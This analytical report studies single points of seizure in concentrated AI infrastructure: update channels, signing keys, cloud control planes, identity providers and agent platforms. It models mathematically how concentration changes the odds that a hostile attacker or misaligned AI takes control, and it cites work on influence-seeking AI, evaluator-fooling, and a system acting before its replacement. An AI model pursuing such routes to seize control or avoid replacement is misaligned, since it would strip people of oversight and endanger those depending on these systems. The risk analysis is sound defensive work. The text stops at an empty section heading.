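# Single points of seizure in concentrated AI infrastructure

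## What a chokepoint is and what it means to seize one

In computing, a chokepoint is a system whose commands or approvals many other systems accept, so whoever controls it can also control them. Cloud providers are chokepoints because they rent out computing power and can start, stop or delete the programs their customers run on it. So are services that check logins for thousands of companies, and servers that supply new software to a vendor's machines. AI has added model services, which run AI models for many users at once, and agent platforms, which run AI programs that act with their users' permissions.

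Seizing a chokepoint means gaining the power to issue commands through it that the machines behind it accept. The chokepoint keeps working, and the machines continue to carry out commands. Breaking the chokepoint would instead leave nobody, including the attacker, able to issue commands through it.

### One command, from a login to a bedside

This example follows a single command through several of these systems. The hospital and its supplier are invented, but the last stretch of the route is real. Infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs into a patient at a set rate, used to stand alone. *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes how they are now networked. Each pump communicates with a pump server over the hospital's wireless network, and the hospital's network has a link to the manufacturer for maintenance.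 The server sends out the pumps' software updates and the "drug library", a file that lists medications with their doses and flow rates. Some hospitals use thousands of pumps, all of which need the current library, and without the server staff may have to adjust them one at a time.

Suppose the manufacturer has found a fault in the pumps' software, and an engineer there wants to send out a corrected version. She first logs in through an identity provider, a service that checks who someone is and issues proof that other systems accept. It checks her password and security key, then sends the next system a short statement that she has logged in. The *Glossary* of digital identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this statement an "assertion" and the system that acts on it a "relying party".

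The relying party checks a digital signature rather than checking her password itself. The identity provider makes this signature with a signing key, a secret number used to mark messages, tokens or software as genuine. Anyone with the matching public number can verify a signature, but only a holder of the secret number can produce one. A thief who copied the secret number could therefore sign statements about people who had never logged in, and the signatures would pass verification.

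Once the login is accepted, the engineer's computer receives an access token, a digital pass that lets its holder use a service without a password. Many tokens work for anyone who has them. The remedy for a stolen token is revocation, which means cancelling a key, token or permission so that systems no longer accept it. Revocation depends on somebody noticing the theft and on the cancellation reaching every system that would otherwise accept the token.

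Her token admits her to the cloud provider where the manufacturer keeps its software. The manufacturer is a tenant there, one of many customers who each have a separate share of the service. Her instructions go to the control plane, the part of a computing service that creates, configures, updates and deletes resources. The data plane does the everyday work, such as answering requests or storing files. Amazon Web Services' *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules from the control plane. When a tenant asks for a new virtual server, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, attaches storage and a network connection, generates credentials and adds security rules. Once running, the server is part of the data plane.

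AWS deliberately keeps data planes simpler than control planes, which makes the data planes less likely to fail. This helps much less against hostile commands than against accidents, because a command to the control plane can delete a healthy server.

The engineer now publishes the new version to the manufacturer's update channel, the route by which a vendor delivers new code, settings or model versions to installed systems. The manufacturer signs the package with its own key. The hospital's pump server fetches the package, verifies the signature, and passes the software to the pumps. Nobody at the hospital has read the code. Each step has checked the one before it, but after the manufacturer signs the package, nothing tests whether the new software does what a doctor would want.

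Good security practice can narrow the route further. In the design that O'Brien and colleagues recommend, the pumps sit in their own network zone, a firewall separates them from the internet and the rest of the hospital, and all outside connections run through the pump server. This protects the pumps from nearly everything except the pump server. People often build chokepoints like this on purpose and for sound reasons, and closing the other routes makes security depend more on the one that remains.

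How much a chokepoint matters depends on its blast radius, the share of systems or people affected when it fails or an attacker compromises it. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 pumps, and 300 hospitals of that size buy from the same manufacturer. Tampering with one pump endangers the patient attached to it. Compromising the hospital's pump server could affect all 2,000 of its pumps, and compromising the manufacturer's update channel could affect 600,000. The blast radius of the manufacturer's identity provider is harder to estimate because the provider's other customers make unrelated products. These figures are upper limits, since a hospital that waits a week before installing updates is outside the update channel's blast radius for that week.

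Many systems can also be compromised together without taking orders from the same place. A common-mode flaw is one weakness present in many seemingly independent systems, as when three rival pump makers use the same free networking code. The flaw isn't a chokepoint, because nobody issues commands through it, but an attacker who finds it may get a similar reach. In *SoK*, a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) see this danger in the whole stack an AI system depends on, from training data and model weights to cloud providers and update channels. Organizations that have no dealings with one another can share much of that stack.

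### AI agents and misaligned systems

The hospital's pharmacy might also use an AI agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, adapt as it goes, use tools and act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. In this example, the pharmacists have allowed the agent to read stock records, order drugs and propose changes to the drug library. It runs on an agent platform, a service that runs AI agents and stores the permissions users have given them. The platform can therefore access this pharmacy's systems and whatever its other customers have opened to their agents, which makes it a chokepoint even if its owners think of it as an office tool. The company that supplies the underlying model is also a chokepoint, because when it replaces the model, every agent that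 runs on the new version may start to behave a little differently on the same day.

A misaligned AI system is one that tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It need not be malicious. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment can arise. In goal misspecification, people train or instruct a system with an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers got better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without getting more of them correct. In the pharmacy, an agent rewarded for reducing dose alarms might propose wider dose limits. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went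 to the old spot.

Misalignment alone does not make people lose control of an AI system. According to Bengio and colleagues, that requires a system that is capable of undermining human control, has a propensity to do so, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this combination is, and some think it will never occur. Chokepoints mainly affect opportunity, which Bengio and colleagues divide into criticality (how important the systems are that the AI touches), access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (what it has authority to do). An agent that helps run the manufacturer's update channel would rate high on all three, unlike a chatbot that answers questions about visiting hours.

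### Outage, espionage, denial and seizure

Four kinds of trouble could reach the hospital through the same chain of systems, and people easily confuse them.

In an outage, a service stops without anyone intending it. For example, if the cooling fails one night in a cloud provider's data center, an infusion pump manufacturer's update service goes down too, and the pumps run on the old drug library until morning.

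Espionage is reading a system's data without permission. For example, an intruder might copy six months of treatment records from a hospital's pump server. Every pump would keep delivering the right dose, and the hospital might not find out for a year.

Denial means that someone withholds access to systems that still work. For example, the manufacturer might suspend the hospital's account in a dispute over an unpaid bill and provide no new libraries or software fixes until the hospital pays.

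Someone who seizes a chokepoint can command the systems that depend on it. For example, a person who has obtained an infusion pump manufacturer's signing key can send out a drug library with altered dose limits, and the pumps will load it because it is properly signed.

Security specialists draw similar lines. O’Brien and colleagues list unauthorized access to patient information, changes to prescribed doses and interference with a pump's function as separate threats. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs attackers' methods, cuts finer in its list of impacts on industrial control systems. Under "denial of control", operators temporarily cannot reach the controls, though the process may still be running. Under "loss of control", they cannot issue commands even after the interference has ended. Under "manipulation of control", the attacker commands the physical process, for instance by changing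 its set points. Of these, only manipulation matches seizure. (Writers on AI use "loss of control" for something larger, the case where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to get it back.)

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it, because enough disruption can stop them from achieving their goals. An attacker who wrecks the pump server, for example, reduces the hospital's control without gaining any. The paper also argues that control comes in levels and is always relative to somebody. Whoever seizes the update channel decides what software the pumps run, but a nurse can still unplug a pump.

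Denial can be hard to distinguish from seizure because suspending an account is itself a command that other systems accept. If the rightful owner suspends it, no seizure has occurred. But an intruder who gets into the manufacturer's control plane and suspends all 300 hospitals has seized the control plane and used it for denial. Espionage can also turn into seizure if the intruder reads a signing key.

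None of this ranks the four by harm, since a long outage could kill more people than a brief seizure. The distinction matters more for judging what past events can prove. A power failure at a data center that stops work at 300 hospitals is good evidence of how many hospitals depend on it, but almost no evidence that anyone could have commanded their pumps. A faulty update that the pumps installed would be much stronger evidence, because it would show that the update channel reaches the pumps and that they run what it delivers. The only open question would be whether a hostile party could have sent the update.

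### Who might do the seizing

Thapa and colleagues consider the usual adversaries of critical infrastructure: opportunists, criminal groups, hacktivists, insiders and state-sponsored groups. An outside hacker targeting the pump manufacturer has to steal a login or find a flaw, while an insider already has a login. A state can also hack the manufacturer, but if it has legal authority over the company, it may only need to send an order. If the company complies, the commands it issues will be genuine.

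An AI system acting on its own goals could break in from outside, or it could use permissions that people had already given it, which would put it roughly in the insider's position. Thapa and colleagues don't list such a system among their adversaries, though they do count misaligned objectives among the ways people lose authority over infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues also mention a mixed case, in which a person designs or instructs an AI system to undermine control. The seizer is then the person, who is using the AI as a tool.

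After the first step, a criminal, a ministry and an AI system often follow the same technical route. The pump server receives a signed file, and a valid signature doesn't show which of them was behind it. A break-in by human hackers is therefore evidence about the AI case too, because it shows that a route was open and how far it led. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI system could have got in the same way, and no evidence about whether one would try.

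NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, a set of rules for services that accept one another's logins, includes a small example of a chokepoint. Some organizations place a go-between, or proxy, between identity providers and the services that rely on them. Users' details and activity all pass through the proxy, so an attacker who compromises it can see them without attacking the systems on either side. NIST's point is about espionage, but it should also apply to issuing commands, because the proxy writes the assertions that the services behind it accept.

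Without the update channel, an attacker who wanted all 600,000 pumps would have to get into 300 hospitals, each with its own network and staff who might notice. With the channel, one signing key might be enough. The manufacturer may guard that key far better than any hospital guards its pumps, in which case the one break-in could be harder than any of the 300. The same trade-off appears wherever banks, power companies and governments depend on the same few providers. Does a society's dependence on a few chokepoints reduce the capabilities a hostile system would need to control it?

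## Why concentration can lower the capability a takeover needs

The argument that it does has four premises.

1. Much of what a society needs runs on machines that carry out any command that arrives in the proper form.
2. A few chokepoints issue or approve the commands for a large share of those machines.
3. Seizing those few chokepoints takes less capability than seizing the machines separately, even though their owners guard them better.
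4. Whoever seizes them can turn command over machines into control over people before anyone takes it back.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should conclude that a hostile system could take control of a society it could not beat in an open fight. But most of the sources for these premises argue for something narrower, and the claim about capability depends heavily on how independent the targets are of one another.

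### Telephone exchanges and power stations

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte made an early version of this argument in *The Technique of Coup d'Etat* (1931), claiming that the Bolsheviks took Petrograd in October 1917 by capturing its technical services. In his telling, Alexander Kerensky's government had 20,000 dependable men in the capital and worried mostly about palaces, ministries and military headquarters. Leon Trotsky, who planned the attack, had about a thousand men and targeted the power stations, railway stations, bridges and telegraph office. For ten days beforehand, unarmed groups of three or four walked through such buildings to memorize their layout. The main power plant had no guards, though its manager had been requesting them for five days. When three sailors arrived, he asked if they were the guards, and they took over the plant's defense. By the evening of October 24,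 the ministers were still in office but could not reach the rest of Russia.

A thousand men beating 20,000 fits the chokepoint argument, but they succeeded because many other soldiers stood aside, in a city already full of deserters. In Malaparte's account, Trotsky says he left the ministers alone for a day because he first had to be sure that the garrison would not rescue them. The account calls for some caution, since Malaparte drew on conversations he had in Russia in 1929, and his dialogue reads like a novel's. Trotsky's own history of the revolution gives a larger part to the masses, who in his view needed a "psychological readjustment" before they would rise.

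Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968) explains how a small group can seize a government. Plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. This works because a large bureaucracy has to run on routine. Officials carry out orders that come from the right source at the right level, whether a minister or a plotter is behind them. According to the Kirkus review of the book, Luttwak lists centralized government among the preconditions for a coup.

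The method fails where officials judge for themselves which orders are proper. Luttwak thinks plotters could carry out a coup in the United Kingdom but would probably not stay in power for long, because the public and the civil service would act to restore a legitimate government. Computers don't judge orders in this way. An infusion pump accepts any properly signed file, so plotters who seize machines should meet less resistance at first than plotters who seize offices. But the nurses and engineers who work with the machines can still judge orders for themselves, so a coup against them would face the same difficulty as one in Britain.

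### Hubs and monocultures

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) tested how much a network depends on a few of its nodes. They simulated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links, while in the other, which they call scale-free, most nodes had few links and a handful of hubs had very many. They then deleted nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that were left. Deleting 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random didn't change this distance, but deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it, and deleting about 18% this way broke the network into fragments. For the evenly linked network, it made little difference which nodes they removed, and the network fell apart at 28%. A map of the real Internet, with 6,209 nodes, was unaffected by random losses of 2.5%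 but broke apart after losing roughly the 3% of nodes with the most links.

People who worry about chokepoints like this result, but it concerns breaking a network rather than commanding it. It may not even hold for the Internet's hardware. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, examined the routers of Abilene, a backbone for American universities, and found the highly connected ones only at the edges, where a failure cuts off local users and nobody else. They also compared two toy networks whose nodes had identical numbers of links. The one with its hubs in the center collapsed when they deleted the hubs. The one with its hubs at the edges did not, and it carried over 100 times as much traffic when intact. Counting a system's connections is therefore a poor way to find the chokepoints. (The two teams were partly looking at different things,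 since the map that Albert and colleagues used shows links between whole networks rather than between routers.)

Doyle and colleagues' account of hijacking is more useful here. The Internet's designers allowed for parts that vanish, so traffic is rerouted around a dead router. The Internet copes badly with parts that "fail on", such as a seized chokepoint, which keep running while an attacker abuses the rules everyone else follows. Doyle and colleagues also point out that the physical limits on routers don't apply to the higher layers of the network, where each layer defines its own pattern of connections. An identity provider can serve a million relying parties without a cable to each one, so such services could well have the central hubs that the hardware lacks.

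*CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists, criticized Microsoft's dominance as a security risk. Its publisher was a trade association that had already warned of software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, so an attacker whose worm could enter one machine could enter nearly all of them without having to guess what software they ran. Spare computers protect against such an attack only if they are of a different kind, because identical ones have the same flaw.

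That argument concerns a common-mode flaw. On chokepoints, Geer and colleagues lean toward concentration, because a unique and indispensable target is easy to identify and a society can gather its best defenders around it. They saw the greatest danger at the edges of the network, where people with little skill in security own powerful machines. The same reasoning would favor three well-guarded cloud providers over a hundred companies that each run their own servers.

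### AI versions of the argument

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes AI systems across the economy going wrong together. Some of them have come to seek influence, and they behave well as long as doing so gains them more of it. Eventually people depend on automation so much that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. The influence-seeking systems then have no reason to keep cooperating, and a war or a serious cyberattack might set off the collapse. The scenario includes correlated failure and a point of no return, but no chokepoint. The systems act alike because similar training and incentives shaped them. Christiano also expects a messy, distributed world to give influence-seeking systems more openings, which is a reason to doubt that spreading out AI infrastructure would help.

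Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, with an argument that doesn't require a coordinated grab for power. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, and that this need shrinks as AI replaces workers. This bears on whether people could resist a seizure, though the paper isn't about chokepoints either. In Petrograd, according to Malaparte, the railway men and telephone clerks walked out too late to matter, and an automated telephone exchange would have had no clerks to walk out at all.

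*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organization Forethought, comes closest to making the chokepoint claim. It is mainly about a head of state, general or company executive who uses AI far more advanced than what existed when it was written. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, so tampering with those systems would affect every institution that uses the workforce. They also argue that an attacker with strong hacking abilities could take over military robots a state has already deployed, and might need only a fraction of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening. They recommend, among other remedies, that governments buy military AI from several providers. A secondary concern is that a leader might stage a coup with misaligned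 AI systems that only seem loyal and later take power for themselves.

Of these authors, only Malaparte, Luttwak and the Forethought team argue that seizing a small part can give control of the whole, and none of them is writing about cloud providers or login services. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that shared models and infrastructure could make failures correlated, but insist that evidence for one step toward catastrophe is not evidence for the next. By that reasoning, a stolen key that reaches 600,000 pumps would show how far an update channel extends, but not that the thief could run a hospital, let alone a country.

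### A hundred small operators or three large ones

A simple calculation shows how the claim about capability could be true. Suppose that a country's essential services depend on 100 operators of equal size. An attacker goes after all of them and has a 20% chance of seizing each, with every outcome independent of the others. On average the attacker ends up with 20 operators. The chance of getting at least 50 is

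$$\sum_{k=50}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{100-k}\approx 2\times 10^{-11},$$

or about 2 in 100 billion.

Now let the 100 operators merge into three of equal size. The big companies hire better security staff, and the attacker's chance against each falls to 2%. The expected share lost falls from 20% to 2%. But two successes now give the attacker more than half of the total, and the chance of at least two is

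$$3(0.02)^2(0.98)+(0.02)^3\approx 0.0012,$$

which is 0.12%, or about 1 in 845. The country has cut its expected losses by a factor of ten and made the loss of half its services about 55 million times more likely. An insurer who looked only at average losses would have approved of the merger.

The one-half threshold is arbitrary, and the example of the few battalions suggests that a smaller share might be enough. If a third were enough, the attacker would need only one of the three large operators and would have a 5.9% chance of success. Against the hundred, the chance would be 0.07%. The gap is much smaller than at one half, but it still favors dispersal.

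Concentration gives a weak attacker a real chance of getting lucky, but it barely changes the capability an attacker needs to succeed more often than not. To have better than even odds of winning at least half the operators, an attacker needs close to a 50% chance against each one, whether there are three or a hundred. An attacker with a 60% chance against each would win at least half the operators 65% of the time in a three-operator country and 98% of the time in a hundred-operator country. Dispersal therefore protects against attackers who would usually fail against a single operator, but it helps those who would usually succeed.

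So the argument is strongest when attackers are willing to gamble, or when many of them try over many years. If 0.12% were the risk in a single year, the risk over 50 years would be nearly 6%. The argument is weaker for the systems Christiano describes, which wait until they are likely to win, although a misaligned system that expected its developer to replace it next month might not wait that long.

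### When the break-ins are not independent

The figure of 2 in 100 billion comes almost entirely from the assumption of independence. Developers increasingly layer AI safety techniques so that one will hold if another fails, and Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that the protection this provides depends on how uncorrelated the failures are.

If there is also a 5% chance that the operators share a flaw that would let an attacker into all of them at once, the hundred small operators have a 5.0% chance of losing at least half, and the three large ones have a 5.1% chance. The large operators are then about 2% more likely than the small ones to lose at least half, down from 55 million times as likely without the shared flaw.

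A flaw doesn't need to affect every operator to do this. If it opens 30 of the hundred, the attacker must still win 20 of the other 70 in the ordinary way, and has a 5% chance of succeeding. If it opens 40, the attacker needs only 10 of the other 60, and the chance rises to 79%. The software variety that Geer and colleagues proposed as a remedy would have to keep any one flaw to less than about a third of the operators.

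The attacker's skill can also link the targets. The 20% may reflect uncertainty about who is attacking. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker is mediocre, with a 15% chance of seizing each small operator, and a 10% chance that the attacker is excellent, with a 65% chance. The average is still 20%, but the excellent attacker almost always seizes half, so the overall chance of losing half is now about 10%. If the three large operators are ten times harder for either attacker to seize, the chance of losing half with them is only 0.18%, so dispersal is far more dangerous here.

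These calculations fit AI systems better than human crews, because every copy of a system has the same skills. They also leave out the limit on labor, which AI systems remove. A crew with time for 40 break-ins cannot seize 50 operators, however skilled it is, and for most of history this shortage of labor has probably protected scattered targets more than their locks have. A system that runs a hundred copies in parallel has no such shortage, and its copies can also try again. With four independent attempts at each target, a 20% chance of success per attempt becomes 59% per target, and the probability of taking half of the hundred operators rises to about 97%. The probability of taking two of the large operators with four attempts at each is only 1.7%.

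Assuming four independent attempts probably overstates the attacker's chances, since identical copies tend to fail in the same way. Attacking a hundred operators at once also gives defenders a hundred chances to notice. If each operator has a 5% chance of spotting the intruder, the chance that none does is 0.6% with a hundred operators and 86% with three. Detection could restore much of dispersal's lost advantage, as long as the warning reaches other operators before the attacks on them succeed.

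### How much better the large providers must be

Large providers do have advantages in defense, as Geer and colleagues said of unique targets in general. But those advantages would have to be very large to make up for the smaller number of targets. If an attacker has a small chance *q* of seizing each of three providers, the chance of seizing at least two is roughly 3*q*². For that chance to be as low as it is with the hundred independent operators, *q* would have to be about 2.7 in a million. Each large provider would then have to be about 75,000 times harder to seize than a small operator, which seems very difficult for any security department to achieve.

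The requirement falls quickly if the alternative is less dispersed. In each row below, the small operators are independent and the attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding against each.

| Number of small operators | Chance of losing at least half | Highest chance allowed against each of three large providers | How many times harder each must be to seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 30 | 10.9% | 1.8 |
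| 20 | 1 in 385 | 3.0% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 1 in 480,000 | 0.084% | 240 |
| 100 | 1 in 47 billion | 0.00027% | 75,000 |

Providers that are ten times harder to seize would thus be a safer choice than 20 independent operators, but not than 50. This comparison depends on how many operators are really independent, which may be far fewer than the number of companies. A hundred hospitals that rent the same software and check logins through the same service may count as ten independent operators, or as one. With the shared flaw described earlier, the three large providers would only have to cut the chance of a flaw common to all of them from 5% to a little under 4.9% to be safer than the hundred small operators, if the small operators stayed at 5%.

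Size also attracts attackers. States and criminals will spend far more to seize a third of a country's services than a hundredth. A provider that resists each serious attempt 98% of the time, but faces ten of them, has an 18% chance of being seized, which is close to the starting figure for the small operators. If all three providers face those odds, the chance of losing at least two is about 9%.

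A large provider can also create some independence internally through threshold signing, which requires several separately held keys to approve a command. Suppose each provider needed approval from two groups, and an attacker had an independent 2% chance of compromising each group. The chance of seizing a given provider would fall to 0.04%, and the chance of seizing two of the three providers to about 1 in 2 million. But if both groups log in through the same identity provider, an attacker may need to compromise only that service.

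## How concentrated AI infrastructure is in 2026

AI infrastructure is divided unequally among operators, and the number of operators depends on the layer. Published figures mostly describe hardware and revenue, because companies disclose those. This report has to use them as a proxy for the number of machines that accept a provider's commands, which is what matters in a seizure.

### From chips to model services

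Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a January summary of data from the research institute Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's share of the chips' total computing power at over 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying most of the rest. In *Where Does Your AI Actually Run?*, Lehmacher cites a higher figure from the Bank for International Settlements, which puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-center GPUs at over 90%. Both figures can be right because the GPU market excludes the other kinds of AI chip that Google and Amazon design. Lehmacher also cites an estimate that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, so Nvidia's rivals probably depend on the same factories.

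But a chip designer doesn't usually run the chips it has sold, though Nvidia has some control through the software updates it supplies. Its 60% share is therefore a better measure of how widely a flaw common to its chips could spread than of who controls them.

The companies that own AI chips can give orders about how they are used. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", which compare each chip's peak speed with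 that of Nvidia's H100.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use separately from ownership. It estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, 0.6 million. The uncertainty is large, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. These totals cover research and training as well as answering users, so they are only a rough guide to each company's share of model services.

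Together the five labs probably used less than half of the world's working AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and other uses such as recommending posts and advertisements. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, finds that the lead in model capabilities has changed hands repeatedly, but that the computing power, data and skills behind the models are strongly concentrated.

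The model layer could catch up in concentration. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power grows a third faster than the total. Their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

The usual figures for cloud hosting come from Synergy Research Group, which tracks what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that this spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services took 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a total of 61%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave the three companies 63% a year earlier. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which also uses Synergy's data, gives them 67% for the second quarter of 2026. A fall of six points in three months is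 hard to believe, so the two 2026 figures probably cover different sets of services.

### Seven and a half equal providers

Economists often summarize such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of each company's squared percentage share. The International Monetary Fund has applied it to the US stock market, according to City AM's *Should we be worried about AI market concentration?* A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the "effective number" of providers, the number of equal companies that would produce the same score.

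Haranas lists 21 cloud companies. After the three leaders come Oracle and Alibaba with 4% each, SpaceX with 3%, three companies with 2% and twelve with about 1%. The index is therefore roughly

$$26^2+19^2+16^2+2(4^2)+3^2+3(2^2)+12(1^2)=1358.$$

The remaining 10% of the market belongs to companies so small that their squared shares add almost nothing to the total. Dividing 10,000 by 1,358 gives an effective number of companies of about 7.4. The market is slightly less concentrated than a year earlier, when the three leaders alone contributed 1,410 points, compared with 1,293 now.

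An effective number of 7.4 providers makes the cloud market look safer than it is. If there were seven equal providers, an attacker would have to seize four to control more than half the market, but seizing the three actual leaders would give them 61%. The index can be even more misleading for a market with one company at 35% and hundreds of tiny rivals. That market's effective number is about eight, but an attacker could capture more than a third of it by breaking into one company.

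Revenue is also a poor guide to who can control the servers. Synergy counts Anthropic as a cloud provider with 2% of the market, though Anthropic rents most of its machines. Someone who seized Amazon's control plane might be able to delete servers that Anthropic depends on, while someone who seized Anthropic's systems would gain no such power over Amazon. Economists still have good reason to track revenue. BIS researchers argue that the decisions of a handful of AI firms can now affect whole economies, through investment and the terms on which others get critical inputs.

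The mismatch is greater in content delivery, the business of carrying websites' traffic through a network of machines close to their visitors. Cloudflare is a major company in this business, but it isn't among the 21 on the list. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in February 2026, one of Cloudflare's automated cleanup jobs treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare, a quarter of all such blocks, and the networks behind them became unreachable. The disruption lasted six hours, and some customers might not have realized that Cloudflare was the source. The outage was an accident, but it was caused by a valid command, so it is better evidence of Cloudflare's reach than any share of revenue.

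Workplace identity is even harder to measure by sales, because companies often get their login service in a bundle with email and office software, so the price is a poor guide to how many systems rely on it. Counting the organizations that depend on a provider would be more informative. For example, an outage in November 2026 showed that police departments, schools, OpenAI and Anthropic all use Microsoft's office services. A count of the machines and accounts that accept each provider's commands would be better still, but providers have little reason to publish one, and it would help attackers.

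### The morning three chatbots failed

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Outages at each are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that it was unusual for all three to be down at once. Anthropic's errors began at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and Grok's at 6:30. ChatGPT's began at 7:43. OpenAI had a fix in place by 8:17 but later recorded a second period of errors, and Anthropic's errors had ended by 9:16. Grok was out for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

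The companies gave different explanations for the outages, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI reported an outage at its computing center in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company did not name the partners or say what had gone wrong.

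In May, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's Memphis data centers, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about as much computing power as 300,000 H100s. Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok also began to fail within seven minutes of each other, which makes a shared cause likely for those two failures, though neither company has confirmed one.

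The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker. It failed more than an hour after the others, and OpenAI had its own explanation. Some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it, which ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports as a possibility. If they were right, services that share no hardware can still fail together, because people use each as a backup for the others. The ChatGPT outage could also have been a coincidence.

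### Two suppliers, one landlord

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses Claude and keeps Grok as a backup. If both services are running in Memphis, a failure there can take away both. The pharmacy might reasonably think it has spread its risk, because it has contracts with two companies whose models were trained separately.

The overlap between landlords goes well beyond Memphis. Epoch AI and ITPro between them identify these suppliers of computing power:

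| AI developer | Outside suppliers of computing power |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave, SpaceX, Microsoft |
| Meta | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google | SpaceX |

Meta and Google also have large fleets of their own. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, serves three of the four developers. The table shows that a contract exists, but not how much capacity it covers or which of a developer's services run on that capacity. A customer usually can't find out either.

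Some of the sharing is indirect. Microsoft gets part of its computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A business that chose Microsoft and one of those smaller companies as independent suppliers could therefore have both workloads in the same building. The big clouds also sell access to other developers' models, so a customer who buys OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through one cloud depends on a single account and control plane for both.

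Two suppliers are much more likely to fail at the same time if they share a landlord. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from the same landlord, they will be down together for about 44 hours a year. Using several landlords helps a developer only if the others have spare capacity when one fails. In May, Epoch AI described supply as tight, with the hourly price of AI chips up by about 30%.

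A landlord can also end the lease. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. He added that "we might need it back at some point". That would be the rightful owner denying access rather than a seizure, but it would affect every customer whose work depended on the building.

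Banks also rely on a few platforms and cloud providers, and the IMF warned in May 2026 that this would probably increase the impact of any one weakness that attackers exploit, as The Star reported in *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June note for the IMF by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), adds that AI can make such shared dependencies more dangerous because attacks may move faster than people can respond. Competing banks can share a cloud provider, so a regulator who examines them one at a time could miss the connection.

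### Drones and data centers

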